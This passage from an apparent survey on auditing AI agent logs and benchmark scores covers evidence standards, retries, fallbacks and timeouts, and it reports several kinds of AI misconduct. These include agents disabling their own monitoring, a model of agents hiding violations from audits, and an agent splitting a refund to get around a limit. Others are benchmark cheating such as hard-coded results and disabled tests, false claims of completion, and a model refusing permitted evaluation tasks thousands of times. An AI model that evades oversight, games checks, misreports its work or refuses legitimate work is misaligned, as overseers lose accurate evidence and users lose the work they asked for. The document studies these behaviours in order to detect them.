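Such a claim is much easier to contradict than to support. In Zhao's invented case, a firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and attachment of each external email through an authorization server, a separate system that issues permissions. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the agent's own chat interface, but the server has no matching approval. If the server's log is complete, that one email contradicts the claim for the whole month. If the server's log for that hour is lost, the auditor can't determine whether the email was approved and reports the lost log as a separate fault.

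An auditor can reach a verdict of "supported" only if an independent record covers the actions, each approval applies to the exact details of its action, and the auditor tests completeness separately from integrity. Zhao proves that this verdict is impossible without these conditions by comparing two possible histories. In the first, the agent sent two approved emails. In the second, it also sent an unapproved one and left it out of its log. The log is identical in both histories, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong for the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, which leaves "undecidable". Signatures and checkpoints don't change this, because the same ones fit both histories.

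The proof assumes that the independent record is accurate and that the company may omit actions but never invents them. Aider's fabricated sentences show that a harness can be made to invent entries, so an auditor can't take the second assumption for granted.

Zhao applies the method to six common claims:

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the one we documented | Versions of the model, tool definitions and controls in the run records, matching those in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the system's controls |
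| Every external action is logged | A two-way match, including the details of each action, with an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
| A person approves every external transmission | A valid approval from the authorization server for each action and its details | What the approver understood, and who is legally responsible |
| The agent follows policy P | The policy text in force, applied to the evidence for logging and approval | Rules about meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
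| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures and a hash chain, checked against keys and a checkpoint that another party holds, plus a completeness test | Whether the log is truly tamper-proof, and events that no second record covers |
| Our evaluation shows that the agent catches excess permissions | The exact thing tested, results for each data source beside a trivial baseline, and a repeat run | Whether the result holds in a new deployment |

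The baseline in the last row matters because a rule that flags every agent scores 0.601 out of 1 on Zhao's own benchmark for excess permissions, close to the 0.654 scored by a set of five security rules.

The method is still untested. Zhao suggests testing it by planting known violations, deleting some of the records and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict.

### From logs to audit records

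Several designs from 2026 separate audit records from ordinary logs to try to produce better evidence. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) treats logs as outputs of an implementation and an audit record as evidence with its own rules on retention, access, integrity and accountability. Tallam makes a similar distinction. An ordinary log is not guaranteed to be complete, whereas an audit record should follow a fixed structure, show whether it has been altered and remain useful to someone who has only some of the records. That person must be able to tell a missing record from a period in which nothing happened.

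Tallam also aims to make audit records "complete by construction" by having a central component issue one for every decision about an action. That guarantee covers only actions that reach the component. *Faramesh* has a narrower aim and records decisions to authorise actions, not their effects. In the refund case, an auditor would learn that the rules allowed an $80 refund, but might not learn that the payment service paid it twice.

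A code change doesn't show which agent sessions produced it. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a format for recording this, mainly for software development. When a developer or agent commits a change (saves it to the project's history), software outside the agent's reach creates a signed statement. The statement records the harness and its version, the accountable person, the start and end times, a hash of the change, and the location and hash of each session log. It can also list models, tools and human reviewers. Before the change goes into use, a gate checks the signature and hashes and blocks the change if anything is missing or doesn't match. An auditor who later finds a fault in the code can trace it to the sessions that produced the code.

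Kainan and Hershman accept that a valid signature does not show that the statement includes every session or that the recorded events are true. Their rule for missing evidence is that "absence is not a pass". GitHub counts a required check that reports "skipped" as satisfied, so the gate has to report a failure when evidence is missing. The rule works better for a missing statement than for a missing session. If three sessions shaped a change and the software captured only two, the statement lists two logs, both pass verification, and the gate lets the change through. Kainan and Hershman report no results from using their design. Both work for JFrog, which sells the kind of registry their design requires.

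Independent checking seems to be rare in published descriptions of agents. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) reviews 63 public papers and documents. Of these, 37 clearly describe monitoring traces, but only four clearly describe independent validation. Companies may have controls that they do not describe in public.

### When agents can hide the evidence

Like the harness or its owner, the agent can be the source of a false record. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). If agents respond to the prospect of an audit, auditing more runs may change both what they do and how well they hide it.

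*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) studies this problem in a theoretical model. The provider sets the penalty and commits in advance to an audit probability. The agent knows this probability, chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and decides how much to conceal. It picks whatever scores best under its training objective. Concealment makes detection less likely but lowers the agent's score.

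In a simplified version, let *g* be the agent's gain from a violation, *c* the cost of concealment, *p* the probability of an audit, *q* the probability that an audit finds the violation, and *S* the penalty. Obeying the rules pays 0, and a violation pays

*g* − *c* − *pqS*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gain from a violation is 10 and the penalty for being caught is 100. An audit finds an open violation 90% of the time. Hiding the violation reduces the gain by 4 and lowers the chance that an audit finds it to 30%.

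| Audit probability | Open violation pays | Hidden violation pays | Agent's best choice | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5 | 4.5 | Violate openly | 4.5% |
| 10% | 1 | 3 | Violate and hide it | 3% |
| 25% | −12.5 | −1.5 | Obey | No violation |

Raising the audit rate from 5% to 10% makes the agent hide its violation, which lowers the chance of catching it. An auditor who detected fewer violations might wrongly conclude that behaviour had improved. The agent obeys only when the rate is above 20%. The provider can audit less by raising the penalty. With a penalty of 1,000, any rate above 2% is enough. Gans and Holden find that rare audits can deter every type of agent if the penalty can grow in this way, evidence survives concealment and agents can't learn in advance which runs the auditor will check.

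If the agent can erase the evidence completely by giving up 4 from its payoff, *q* becomes zero and the hidden violation always yields 6, regardless of the number of audits or the size of the penalty. The provider then has to make concealment harder, increase the amount it takes from the agent's payoff, or make the violation less rewarding. Gans and Holden suggest giving credit for stopping when a task has no authorised solution. A credit of 7 would exceed the payoff from the hidden violation here, but it might also lead an agent to give up on tasks it could finish properly.

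Advance knowledge of the audits does similar damage. If the agent can give up 1 unit of payoff to learn whether the auditor will check its run, it can violate openly in unchecked runs only, for an expected gain of 10(1 − *p*) − 1. This is positive as long as fewer than 90% of runs are audited, whatever the penalty. An auditor can avoid the problem by choosing runs at random after they finish. A second record that the agent cannot write to helps against erasure because it keeps *q* above zero.

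The model contains no measurements, and its weakest assumption for current agents may be that a penalty works as intended. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a penalty written into a training objective may not change how an agent ranks its actions, and that an agent may give up nothing by concealment if it uses the provider's computers to do it.

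## Reading tool errors, retries, fallbacks and timeouts

Tool errors, retries, fallbacks and timeouts are common in agent logs, and most are harmless. Each can have several causes, only some of which have to do with the model. You usually can't tell from an outcome score whether any of these events occurred.

### Tool errors

A tool error is a failed tool call. It appears in telemetry as a span with an error status and in the transcript as a tool result containing an error message. The two records can differ. For example, a command-line tool may start normally, run a program that crashes, and return the crash message as ordinary output, so the span is marked as a success. An auditor who counts only failed spans will miss these errors, so it's worth searching the tool results as well.

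The usual causes are a wrong request by the model, a broken tool and a blocked permission. Where a tool is a web service, its standard status codes give a first hint:

| Cause | Typical sign | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong request | Code 400, or a message about an unknown parameter | Compare the call with the tool definition that the model received |
| Broken tool | Code 500, or no connection | See whether correct calls from other runs failed at the same time |
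| Blocked permission | Code 403, or "permission denied" | Compare the call with the permission rules in force |

Researchers have divided these categories further. *Agent-Diff* (2026) splits wrong requests into four types: choosing the wrong function of a service, misusing its parameters, writing a call that software can't parse, and writing code that fails when it runs. *TRAIL* (2025), a set of 148 annotated traces, distinguishes execution failures (such as errors from an outside service) from reasoning and planning errors.

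A Princeton senior thesis, *Execution Trace Analysis for Understanding AI Agent Behavior* (2026), sorts errors in runs on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming tasks, into model errors, scaffold errors, infrastructure errors and propagated errors. Propagated errors are easy to overlook. If an agent saves a file under the wrong name at step 3, its attempt to read the file at step 9 will fail, even though the tool works and the request looks sensible. The thesis also found that more complex scaffolds raised costs and lowered accuracy, even with a strong model, because they led to excessive planning and growing context. It covers only one benchmark, so this finding may not hold for other kinds of work.

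Some errors can't be clearly attributed to either the model or the harness. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared harnesses on realistic office, data and programming tasks. In a later, larger version of the benchmark, the researchers looked at how models used the tools in a harness called Goose. Qwen3.8 often tried to open text files with Goose's image reader. In a sample of 80 runs, the researchers recorded 35 cases of this model choosing the wrong type of tool. They recorded none for the same model in another harness, OpenCode, and none for Gemma 4 in Goose. The sampled tasks differed, so the counts are not an exact comparison, but they suggest that the error came from combining Qwen3.8 with Goose, and that a company could fix it by changing either one.

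In the same data, tool errors were a poor guide to a run's result. Yao and colleagues had a model label the errors in 5,600 runs, and two people who separately reviewed 100 runs agreed with its labels almost every time. The agents recovered completely from 655 of the 729 mistaken tool calls, or 90%. Of the runs with at least one such mistake, 28% received full credit, compared with 25% of all runs in the sample, a share the researchers had set when they selected it. Runs with tool errors therefore did about as well as the rest.

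The agent's actions after an error are more informative than the error itself. In the first version of *Harness-Bench*, which had 5,194 runs on 106 tasks, 24.6% of the failed runs contained a tool error or blocked command from which the agent did not recover effectively. In one run from the later version, Qwen3.8 correctly noted in its reasoning that it was using the wrong tool and an incomplete file name, but it repeated both mistakes in its next calls. It never wrote the required plan, and it scored zero. An auditor who read only its reasoning might have concluded that it had solved the problem.

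### What an agent does after a refusal

A permission denial differs from other tool errors because somebody may have intended to block the action. The agent can stop, ask for approval or look for another way to do it. Its choice is evidence about its conduct that a final score may not capture.

Suppose the shop from the refund example limits its agent to $100 per refund. A customer returns a $600 table, and the agent requests a $600 refund. The payment service rejects it with an error that cites the limit. The agent then requests six $100 refunds, and all of them succeed. A grader that checks whether the customer received $600 records a pass. The log contains one error followed by six successful requests, which the agent used to get around the limit.

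Before calling this a deliberate evasion, the auditor should read the exact message the model received. If the harness replaced the refusal with "request failed, please try again", trying again was reasonable. The auditor should also find out which component repeated the request, since an automatic retry is not a decision by the model. The rule may also allow the refunds. If the customer had returned six chairs at $100 each and the limit applied per item, six refunds would be correct.

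Tests that look only at outcomes are known to miss rule violations of this kind. *Willful Disobedience* describes a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks the agent's runs against them. Its developers tried it on 424 simulated customer-service runs. A tool like this can find the six refunds only if the limit is in the instructions, but many permission rules exist only in the settings of the harness or an outside service.

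### Retries

In telemetry, a retry looks like two or more similar operations in a row, with a failure before each repeat. Retries rarely matter for requests to read data, but they may duplicate a payment, email or order, as in the double refund, which the outcome score did not reflect.

Two payment requests can result in a single payment. Many payment services accept an idempotency key, an identifier that the harness sends with a request and reuses if it has to resend it. The service acts only once on each key. If an auditor finds two requests with the same key and a single ledger entry, the second request was a retry that worked as intended.

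Repeated entries may not be retries. An agent waiting for a long job may check its status every ten seconds, and each of those calls succeeds. The records can also be wrong. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined two leaderboards and found a cost that the software had counted twice and an action that the agent never took, both of which looked like ordinary results.

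Some retries have no realistic chance of working. Yao and colleagues describe two runs in which the harness's next request was rejected because the conversation had grown too long. A harness called Nanobot sent essentially the same 115 messages again and received the same rejection. Another harness, Goose, asked the model for a summary before retrying, which cut the input from 64,007 tokens to 8,398, and the run continued. An auditor who only counted attempts would credit both harnesses with attempting a recovery.

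Retries can also raise a score. If a harness runs a whole task again after a failure and submits only the successful attempt, the result measures several attempts while appearing to measure one. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If each independent attempt has a 40% chance of success, at least one of three will succeed 1 − 0.6<sup>3</sup> = 78.4% of the time. An agent that made three hidden attempts would therefore appear almost twice as capable as the same agent with one. The harness would need a way to pick out a successful attempt to submit, such as a set of tests.

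The gain is smaller when tasks vary in difficulty, because repeating an impossible task doesn't help. All three columns below start from an average of 40%:

| Attempts | Every task has a 40% chance | Half the tasks have a 70% chance, half have 10% | 40% of tasks always succeed, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 55% | 40% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 62.2% | 40% |
| 5 | 92.2% | 70.4% | 40% |

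The second column is therefore the most that blind repetition can add, though an agent that learns from its failed attempts could do better. To correct a published score for hidden attempts, an auditor needs the result of each attempt on each task, because the average alone is compatible with every column.

There are few published measurements of retries. The first version of *Harness-Bench* left each harness's own retry behaviour in place and did not report how often the harnesses retried. The later version counts requests to the model's provider, but does not separate retries from other requests, such as those for summaries or to helper agents. With the model GPT Sol, the typical run took 26 requests in Nanobot and between 9 and 15 in the six other harnesses. Retries might explain some of that difference, but we can't tell how much from these counts.

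### Fallbacks

As in the refund run, a fallback usually appears as a failed model call followed by a call to a different model. Two model names in a log are not enough to show that anything failed, because many harnesses use a second model by design. For example, OpenCode may send a separate request to generate a title for the conversation. The *SciCode Leaderboard* lists a "primary model" for each agent and explains that some agents also use a secondary one.

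When fallbacks do occur, the outcome score blends the results of two models. Let *f* be the share of runs that the replacement model finished, *a* the success rate of the runs that the original model finished, and *b* the success rate of the others. The score is

(1 − *f*)*a* + *fb*

Suppose a company reports a score for model A from 1,000 runs. Model A finished 800 of them and solved 480, so *a* is 60%. Model B took over in the other 200 and solved 80, so *b* is 40%. The score is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%.

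From the log alone, we can conclude only that model A's true score lies between 48%, if it would have failed all 200 handed-over runs, and 68%, if it would have solved them all. It solved 60% of the other 800 runs, but the handed-over runs may have been harder. If model A would have solved only 60 of those 200, its own score would be 540 out of 1,000, or 54%, and the fallbacks would have raised the result by two points rather than lowered it. A rival model that scored 58% without any fallbacks could therefore be better or worse than model A.

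The timing of the fallbacks helps narrow this range. If they all fell within a ten-minute server outage, they probably affected tasks more or less at random, and 60% is a fair estimate for model A. If they mostly occurred in long runs or on particular tasks, that estimate is probably biased. The most direct check is to rerun the 200 tasks with fallbacks switched off.

Fallbacks also affect safety claims, because a company may have tested model A carefully but then switched one run in five to a model that behaves differently. If a switched run includes a harmful act, the auditor has to establish which model requested it and whether an earlier message from the other model prompted it. Data on how often fallbacks occur in practice seem to be even scarcer than data on retries.

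### Timeouts

An operation that times out may still have succeeded, as the first refund did. A run that times out leaves only a partial final answer in the log, or none. Benchmarks usually count such a run as a failure, but timing out doesn't show that the agent was unable to do the task.

An auditor should therefore calculate the success rate twice, once over all runs and once over the finished ones. The choice can change which agent looks better, as in this invented comparison:

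| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 200 | 200 |
| Solved | 120 | 124 |
| Finished without a solution | 40 | 66 |
| Timed out | 40 | 10 |
| Success over all runs | 60% | 62% |
| Success over finished runs | 75% | 65% |
| Possible range without the time limit | 60–80% | 62–67% |

For a customer who needs an answer within the time limit, the rate over all runs is the right measure, and agent Y is slightly better. The rate over finished runs comes closer to measuring ability, but it probably overstates agent X's ability, because hard tasks take longer and are more likely to time out. The last row requires no guess about the unfinished runs, because it counts them first as all failures and then as all successes.

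*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports timeout rates for entries on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. One entry solved 76.4% of its 445 attempts (about 340) and timed out in 7.9% (about 35). If every timeout counted as a failure, the agent solved 83% of the attempts it finished. If some timed-out attempts passed because the agent had already done the work, this rate was lower.

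A timeout may have a cause outside the agent, such as a slow model provider or an overloaded test machine. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same programming tasks with several models. In their simplest harness, the runs took 3.6 hours in total with GPT-5.4 and 19.6 hours with Kimi K2.6, which also processed about three times as many tokens. A tight time limit would have penalised Kimi partly for the speed of its servers. A step limit avoids this but penalises agents that work in small steps. In the same harness, agents often found a plausible fix and then ran out of their 50 steps.

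Extra time would not save every run, though. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. The median run had 27 steps, but the median decisive error came at step 7. An auditor who finds a timeout at step 60 should look for the last point where the agent was still making progress and start the explanation there.

### Failures that produce no error

An agent can waste a whole run without causing any tool errors. The UK AI Security Institute found several examples in 6,390 transcripts from its own cybersecurity tests. Nine models each made ten attempts at each of 71 tasks, in which the agent had to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The institute anonymised the models as A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, with the letter standing for the developer.

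The main result was a pass rate, the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. The newest model from each developer reached 55%. The repeated attempts were part of the stated measure, so they were not misleading. The institute wanted to know whether the rates reflected what the models could do.

A monitor that looked for failed tool calls would have found little wrong with model B4, even though the model was refusing to do the work. About 30% of its transcripts were unusually long, at around 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically entered this sentence into the tool for submitting flags, which it called about 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or roughly 85 times per attempt. The calls were well formed, and the institute found almost no parsing errors in the logs.

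Other models gave up more gradually. Their instructions were to call a tool in every message, and the harness automatically inserted a message asking them to continue whenever they did not. A fully compliant model would have had a tool-call rate near 100%. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, reports that models B1, B2 and B3 had rates below 75% and that two agents had rates below 50%. On ten tasks that these three models failed to solve, 20% to 60% of their messages stated that the task was impossible, asked for more information or gave the user instructions.

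In these runs, an attempt stopped only when the agent found the flag, filled the model's context window or used 2.5 million tokens. B4's refusal could therefore have the same stop reason as a failed attempt by A4, which kept switching between approaches. Different instructions might have prevented the refusal, while A4's failure looks more like a limit of ability.

The institute could not say how much better B4 would have scored if it had engaged with every task. The behaviour may also be dated, since the models came out between February 2024 and May 2025 and the newest ones almost never gave up. However, 10% of B5's transcripts still contained a refusal, and 31% contained a warning about the provider's usage policy. The scans for giving up covered only a sample of tasks, and staff checked the scans' accuracy by looking at examples.

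A mistaken claim of success also leaves no error in the log. Of the 5,600 runs that Yao and colleagues sampled, 948 contained a faulty check, a claim of completion that conflicted with visible evidence, or a final check that skipped a stated requirement. Of those 948 runs, 24 (2.5%) received full credit, compared with 28% of the runs with mistaken tool calls, which are visible in the log.

### The case for disclosing the harness

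Most of the events described so far depend on harness settings for how often to retry, when to switch models and how long to wait. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that scaffold or environment design often creates the barriers agents meet. Two agents with the same model can therefore produce very different logs and scores.

*MedicalHarness* (2026) represents an agent as a pair, (*m*, *h*), of a model and a harness. Changing the retry policy or the time limit changes *h* and therefore the agent. A fallback changes *m* in the middle of a run, so no single pair describes the whole run.

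Zhang and colleagues argue that researchers should not compare models on long tasks unless they disclose the harness. A score depends on both the model and the harness, but leaderboards tend to attribute it to the model, so an improvement in the harness can look like an improvement in the model. They accept comparisons that run every model in the same disclosed harness, or that test several models in several harnesses and report how much the model and the harness each contribute.

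They tried the second method with three models and three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. The minimal harness had few aids. The improved one compressed the conversation, offered fewer tools and repeated failed tool calls. The full one also checked the agent's work and could return to an earlier state. Each score is the average of two runs through the tasks:

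| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Zhang and colleagues found that changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The variance, which measures how widely scores spread around their average, averaged 18.48 across harnesses and 2.37 across models, a ratio of 7.8. Each model came first in one of the three harnesses.

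The ratio depends heavily on the study's design. Zhang and colleagues chose models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard and built harnesses that ranged from bare to elaborate, so they could expect results to vary little between models and a lot between harnesses. They say the ratio is not universal and limit their claim to comparable leading models on long tasks. Some of the changes in ranking are also fragile. In the improved harness, Kimi leads GPT-5.4 by half a point, which is one solved task in 200 attempts.

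Other comparisons give a more mixed picture:

- On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the same survey that lists timeout rates found that GPT-5 scored 33.9% with Mini-SWE-Agent and 49.6% with Codex CLI.
- *How good is your harness?*, a statistical analysis of the same benchmark, found that choosing the best harness gains about as much as choosing the best model.
- Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. The harness changed a model's pass rate by at most 8 points, but it changed the number of tokens per solved task by up to 40 times.
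- *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites an analysis in which scores varied more between models than between harnesses.

The two versions of *Harness-Bench* differ on how much the harness affects scores and on how Nanobot ranks. In the first version, which ran the same eight models in each harness, the average score ranged from 52.4 for OpenClaw to 76.2 for Nanobot. In the later version, which had different tasks, models and scoring, Nanobot had the lowest average in every group of tasks that the researchers compared. The harness also mattered less for most models. The standard deviation of a model's average score across seven harnesses was between 1.4 and 3.0 points for nine of the ten models, but 14.6 for Qwen3.8.

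The evidence is too mixed to show that the harness generally matters more than the model, but it is enough to justify disclosing the harness. Zhang and colleagues note that papers often present gains of two to four points as meaningful advances in a model, and an undisclosed change of harness can easily produce a difference that large.

They propose publishing a "harness card" with each score. It would list the time and step limits, the errors that trigger a retry, the retry policy and the stopping rule, among other settings. The card would need to be detailed. They describe the minimal harness in their own experiment as having no retry logic, but its full specification allows one retry after a malformed output. The card has no explicit field for a fallback model, although "escalation behavior" might cover it.

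An auditor could learn from a card that a harness can make three attempts, but not how many it made. The evaluator would have to publish counts of retries, fallbacks and timeouts alongside the score, ideally for each run. Zhang and colleagues suggest a related measure, the probability that an agent returns to productive work within a certain number of steps after an error, but they have not yet measured it. Their experiment also does not isolate the effect of retries, because the improved harness introduced them along with several other changes.

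Disclosure also allows selective reporting, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A company could try twenty harnesses, publish the best score and fill in an accurate card for that harness. Running every model in one fixed harness would prevent this, but any fixed harness suits some models better than others, and customers may use a different one.

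## Testing whether a benchmark score means what it seems to mean

When a company reports that its agent solved 60% of a benchmark, most readers want to know what the agent can do beyond those tasks, whether it would be useful to them and whether it is safe. Hidden retries and fallbacks can distort the score, but even an accurate score supports these wider conclusions only if further assumptions hold. An auditor can use the logs to test those assumptions.

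### Three inferences from one score

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of agent logs, grouped the anomalies they found and compared them with reports from organisations that test leading models. They conclude that readers draw three separate inferences from a score, each of which can fail while the others hold:

| Inference | How it can fail | What to look for in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| From the score to the agent's capability (internal validity) | The agent copied the answer, or a broken tool stopped an agent that could have found it | Where each answer came from, and what caused each failure |
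| From capability to usefulness in deployment (external validity) | Real customers push harder than simulated ones, or the work passes the tests but nobody would want it | Conduct and quality that the grader ignores |
| From capability to safety | The agent breaks a rule or harms somebody on the way to a correct result | Actions with consequences, and any visible reasoning about deceiving the evaluators |

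The first two names come from measurement theory, and the boundary between them depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. If a token limit stops an agent halfway through a task, the score is an inaccurate measure of the agent's overall ability, but it may accurately reflect how the agent performs within that limit.

The inference also determines how much evidence an auditor needs. A single deleted database is enough to show a safety problem, and a person can easily confirm it, so the main risk is missing a case. Correcting a score is harder, because false alarms and missed cases both bias the corrected figure. Different inferences also require different parts of the log. For example, an auditor needs the full instructions an agent received to tell whether it took a forbidden shortcut.

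### Answers the agent did not work out

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a public collection of scores and agent logs, contains a good deal of this kind of evidence. A Princeton-led team ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000 and produced 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, too much for anyone to read. The team therefore took 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks, about a tenth of the total, and had GPT-5 search them for six kinds of event, including tool failures, instruction violations and shortcuts.

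On AssistantBench, which asks agents to research questions on the web, agents came across the official answer eight times, in a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face or in a research paper, without necessarily looking for it. *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) describes one case in which the dataset turned up in a web search and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the link. Agents didn't always use the answer. In one published example, GPT-4.1 saw it in a paper's summary, decided against using it and went on with the task. An auditor who counted every visit to Hugging Face as cheating would include some honest runs, so it is worth checking whether the submitted answer depends on the page.

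CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers by running the papers' code. When one script produced errors, DeepSeek V3 edited the file to insert made-up values. On SciCode, Gemini 2.0 Flash had to calculate a set of physics values and instead returned a matrix of zeros. The researchers report "multiple instances" of such hard-coded results but no rate, and they checked the judge's accuracy only on runs that it had flagged, so their work doesn't establish how common these shortcuts are.

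One leak came from the benchmark's own code rather than the agents' conduct. The official code for τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, comes with a scaffold that shows the model worked examples, and the log analysis revealed that these included real test tasks. Anyone who saw only the scores would have thought the models were rather good at customer service. The researchers had already spent about $1,000 on runs with that scaffold, and they threw out all of its scores.

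The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published counts. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, say that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it. They distinguish solution contamination, where the agent gets hold of information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the job. CAISI searched its old transcripts with a language model, and people confirmed every successful case:

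| Benchmark | Task | What some agents did instead | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Find a hidden string by solving a hacking puzzle | Found the string or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair a real software fault | Read a newer version of the code, which contained the repair | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair a real software fault | Disabled a check, or added code that only served to pass the tests | 0.2% |
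| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Attack a server through a specified flaw | Crashed the server in some other way | 4.8% |

In one CVE-Bench run, GPT-4o had to write a request that would send the server into an endless loop. Instead, it streamed random data until the server stopped responding. The grader checked only whether the server was down, so the run passed.

These shares are lower bounds, and pooling the models understates the share for some of them. All the cases of disabled checks and test-only code on SWE-bench came from o4-mini, which passed five of 498 tasks this way. That is one percentage point of its score, compared with 0.2% when the models are pooled. Failed attempts were much more common. CAISI found that all 14 models in one comparison tried to guess a Cybench string at least once, and none ever guessed right. Failed attempts don't inflate a score, so they matter when an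 auditor is assessing a model's conduct rather than its capability.

"Cheating" may be too strong a word for some of these runs. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that its prompts did not forbid agents from searching the internet for Cybench answers or require them to use the specified flaw on CVE-Bench. CAISI has since added both rules. An agent can invalidate a score without breaking any rule, and an auditor who reports such a run should say which instructions the agent had.

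CAISI published its counts in late 2025, on models that are now old. The newer figures are mostly much higher. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests attempted it at least some of the time. For GPT-5.4 the share of runs was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to its knowledge no successful cheating has got into those results. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. They measure the damage as

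*G* = *S*<sub>exploit</sub> − *S*<sub>intended</sub>

which is the score with the shortcut minus the score for doing the task as intended. In the pairs they compared, *G* was between 0.45 and 1.00. If scores run from 0 to 1, a gap of 1.00 means that the whole score came from the shortcut.

The most detailed recent audit comes from Scale AI, the company behind the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. They counted a violation only when the log showed a specific trick, a deliberate choice to use it (unless the act was deceptive in itself) and a link to the grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with at least one violation rose steeply and then collapsed:

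| Developer | Earlier model | Peak | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 24% | Claude Fable 5: 73% | Claude Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

A common trick was to read the reference solution in the project's git history, a record of code changes that included the later fix. Access to that history and to the internet varied between runs, so Luo and colleagues treat the trend as descriptive.

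The fall in violations at the end needs a correction because the audit looked only at passes. A model that stops exploiting a task often fails it, and the task then drops out of the count. Fable 5 passed 49 of the compared tasks, with violations on 36 of them. Fable 5.1 passed 36, with violations on four. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had violations on 24, so the like-for-like fall is from 67% to 11%, which is still very large.

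Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, but on 12 of those 13, Fable 5's pass had involved a violation. Most of the drop therefore reflects greater honesty, though anyone who had only the pass rates would mistake it for a loss of ability.

### Repairing the benchmark instead

Kirgis and colleagues accept that all of these are faults in the benchmarks and that, in theory, if evaluators closed the loopholes, nobody would have to read logs to know what a score means. They argue, however, that shortcuts get harder to foresee as tasks get longer and agents more capable.

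Many repairs are easy and effective. SWE-bench Verified normally restores its test files before grading, so agents that tampered with them gained nothing. Other repairs can also restrict legitimate work. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, but agents in its cybersecurity tests had good reasons to go online, such as reading documentation or looking up the factors of large numbers. Banning internet access in those tests would prevent some cheating, but it would also exclude some of the ability they should measure, so CAISI allows approved sites and the installation of software packages.

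The objection has better support than Kirgis and colleagues give it. Luo and colleagues describe BenchJack, a tool that inspects a benchmark for flaws in advance. It got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving the intended tasks. Its developers point out that reading logs is reactive, since an evaluator who only reads logs may not learn of a flaw until some agent has used it.

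But it is hard to know whether a repair has worked without looking at new runs. Luo and colleagues repaired tasks in three case studies and replayed the recorded exploit each time. One patch blocked the recorded exploit but left the protected information reachable by another route. So they also ran fresh agents on the repaired tasks and audited every new pass by the original standard. After the final patches, no attempt reached the protected information and all the passes were legitimate. This is a good result for benchmark repair, though it covers only a handful of tasks.

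The model developer Poolside similarly checked its own scores. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), all four agent benchmarks the company used were open to cheating through git history or web searches. Poolside removed the git history where that was the problem, then had a model judge and human reviewers check its runs. They found no significant cheating. Outsiders have to take the company's word for this, but the checks gave Poolside a reason to trust its scores.

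Fixing a benchmark also does not correct scores that are already public. When users discovered that SWE-bench's git history revealed solutions, they could estimate the effect on old leaderboard entries because SWE-bench had published the logs. CAISI learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they had run the same benchmark without internet access, whereas CAISI had allowed it. The benchmark's documentation did not settle whether access should be allowed.

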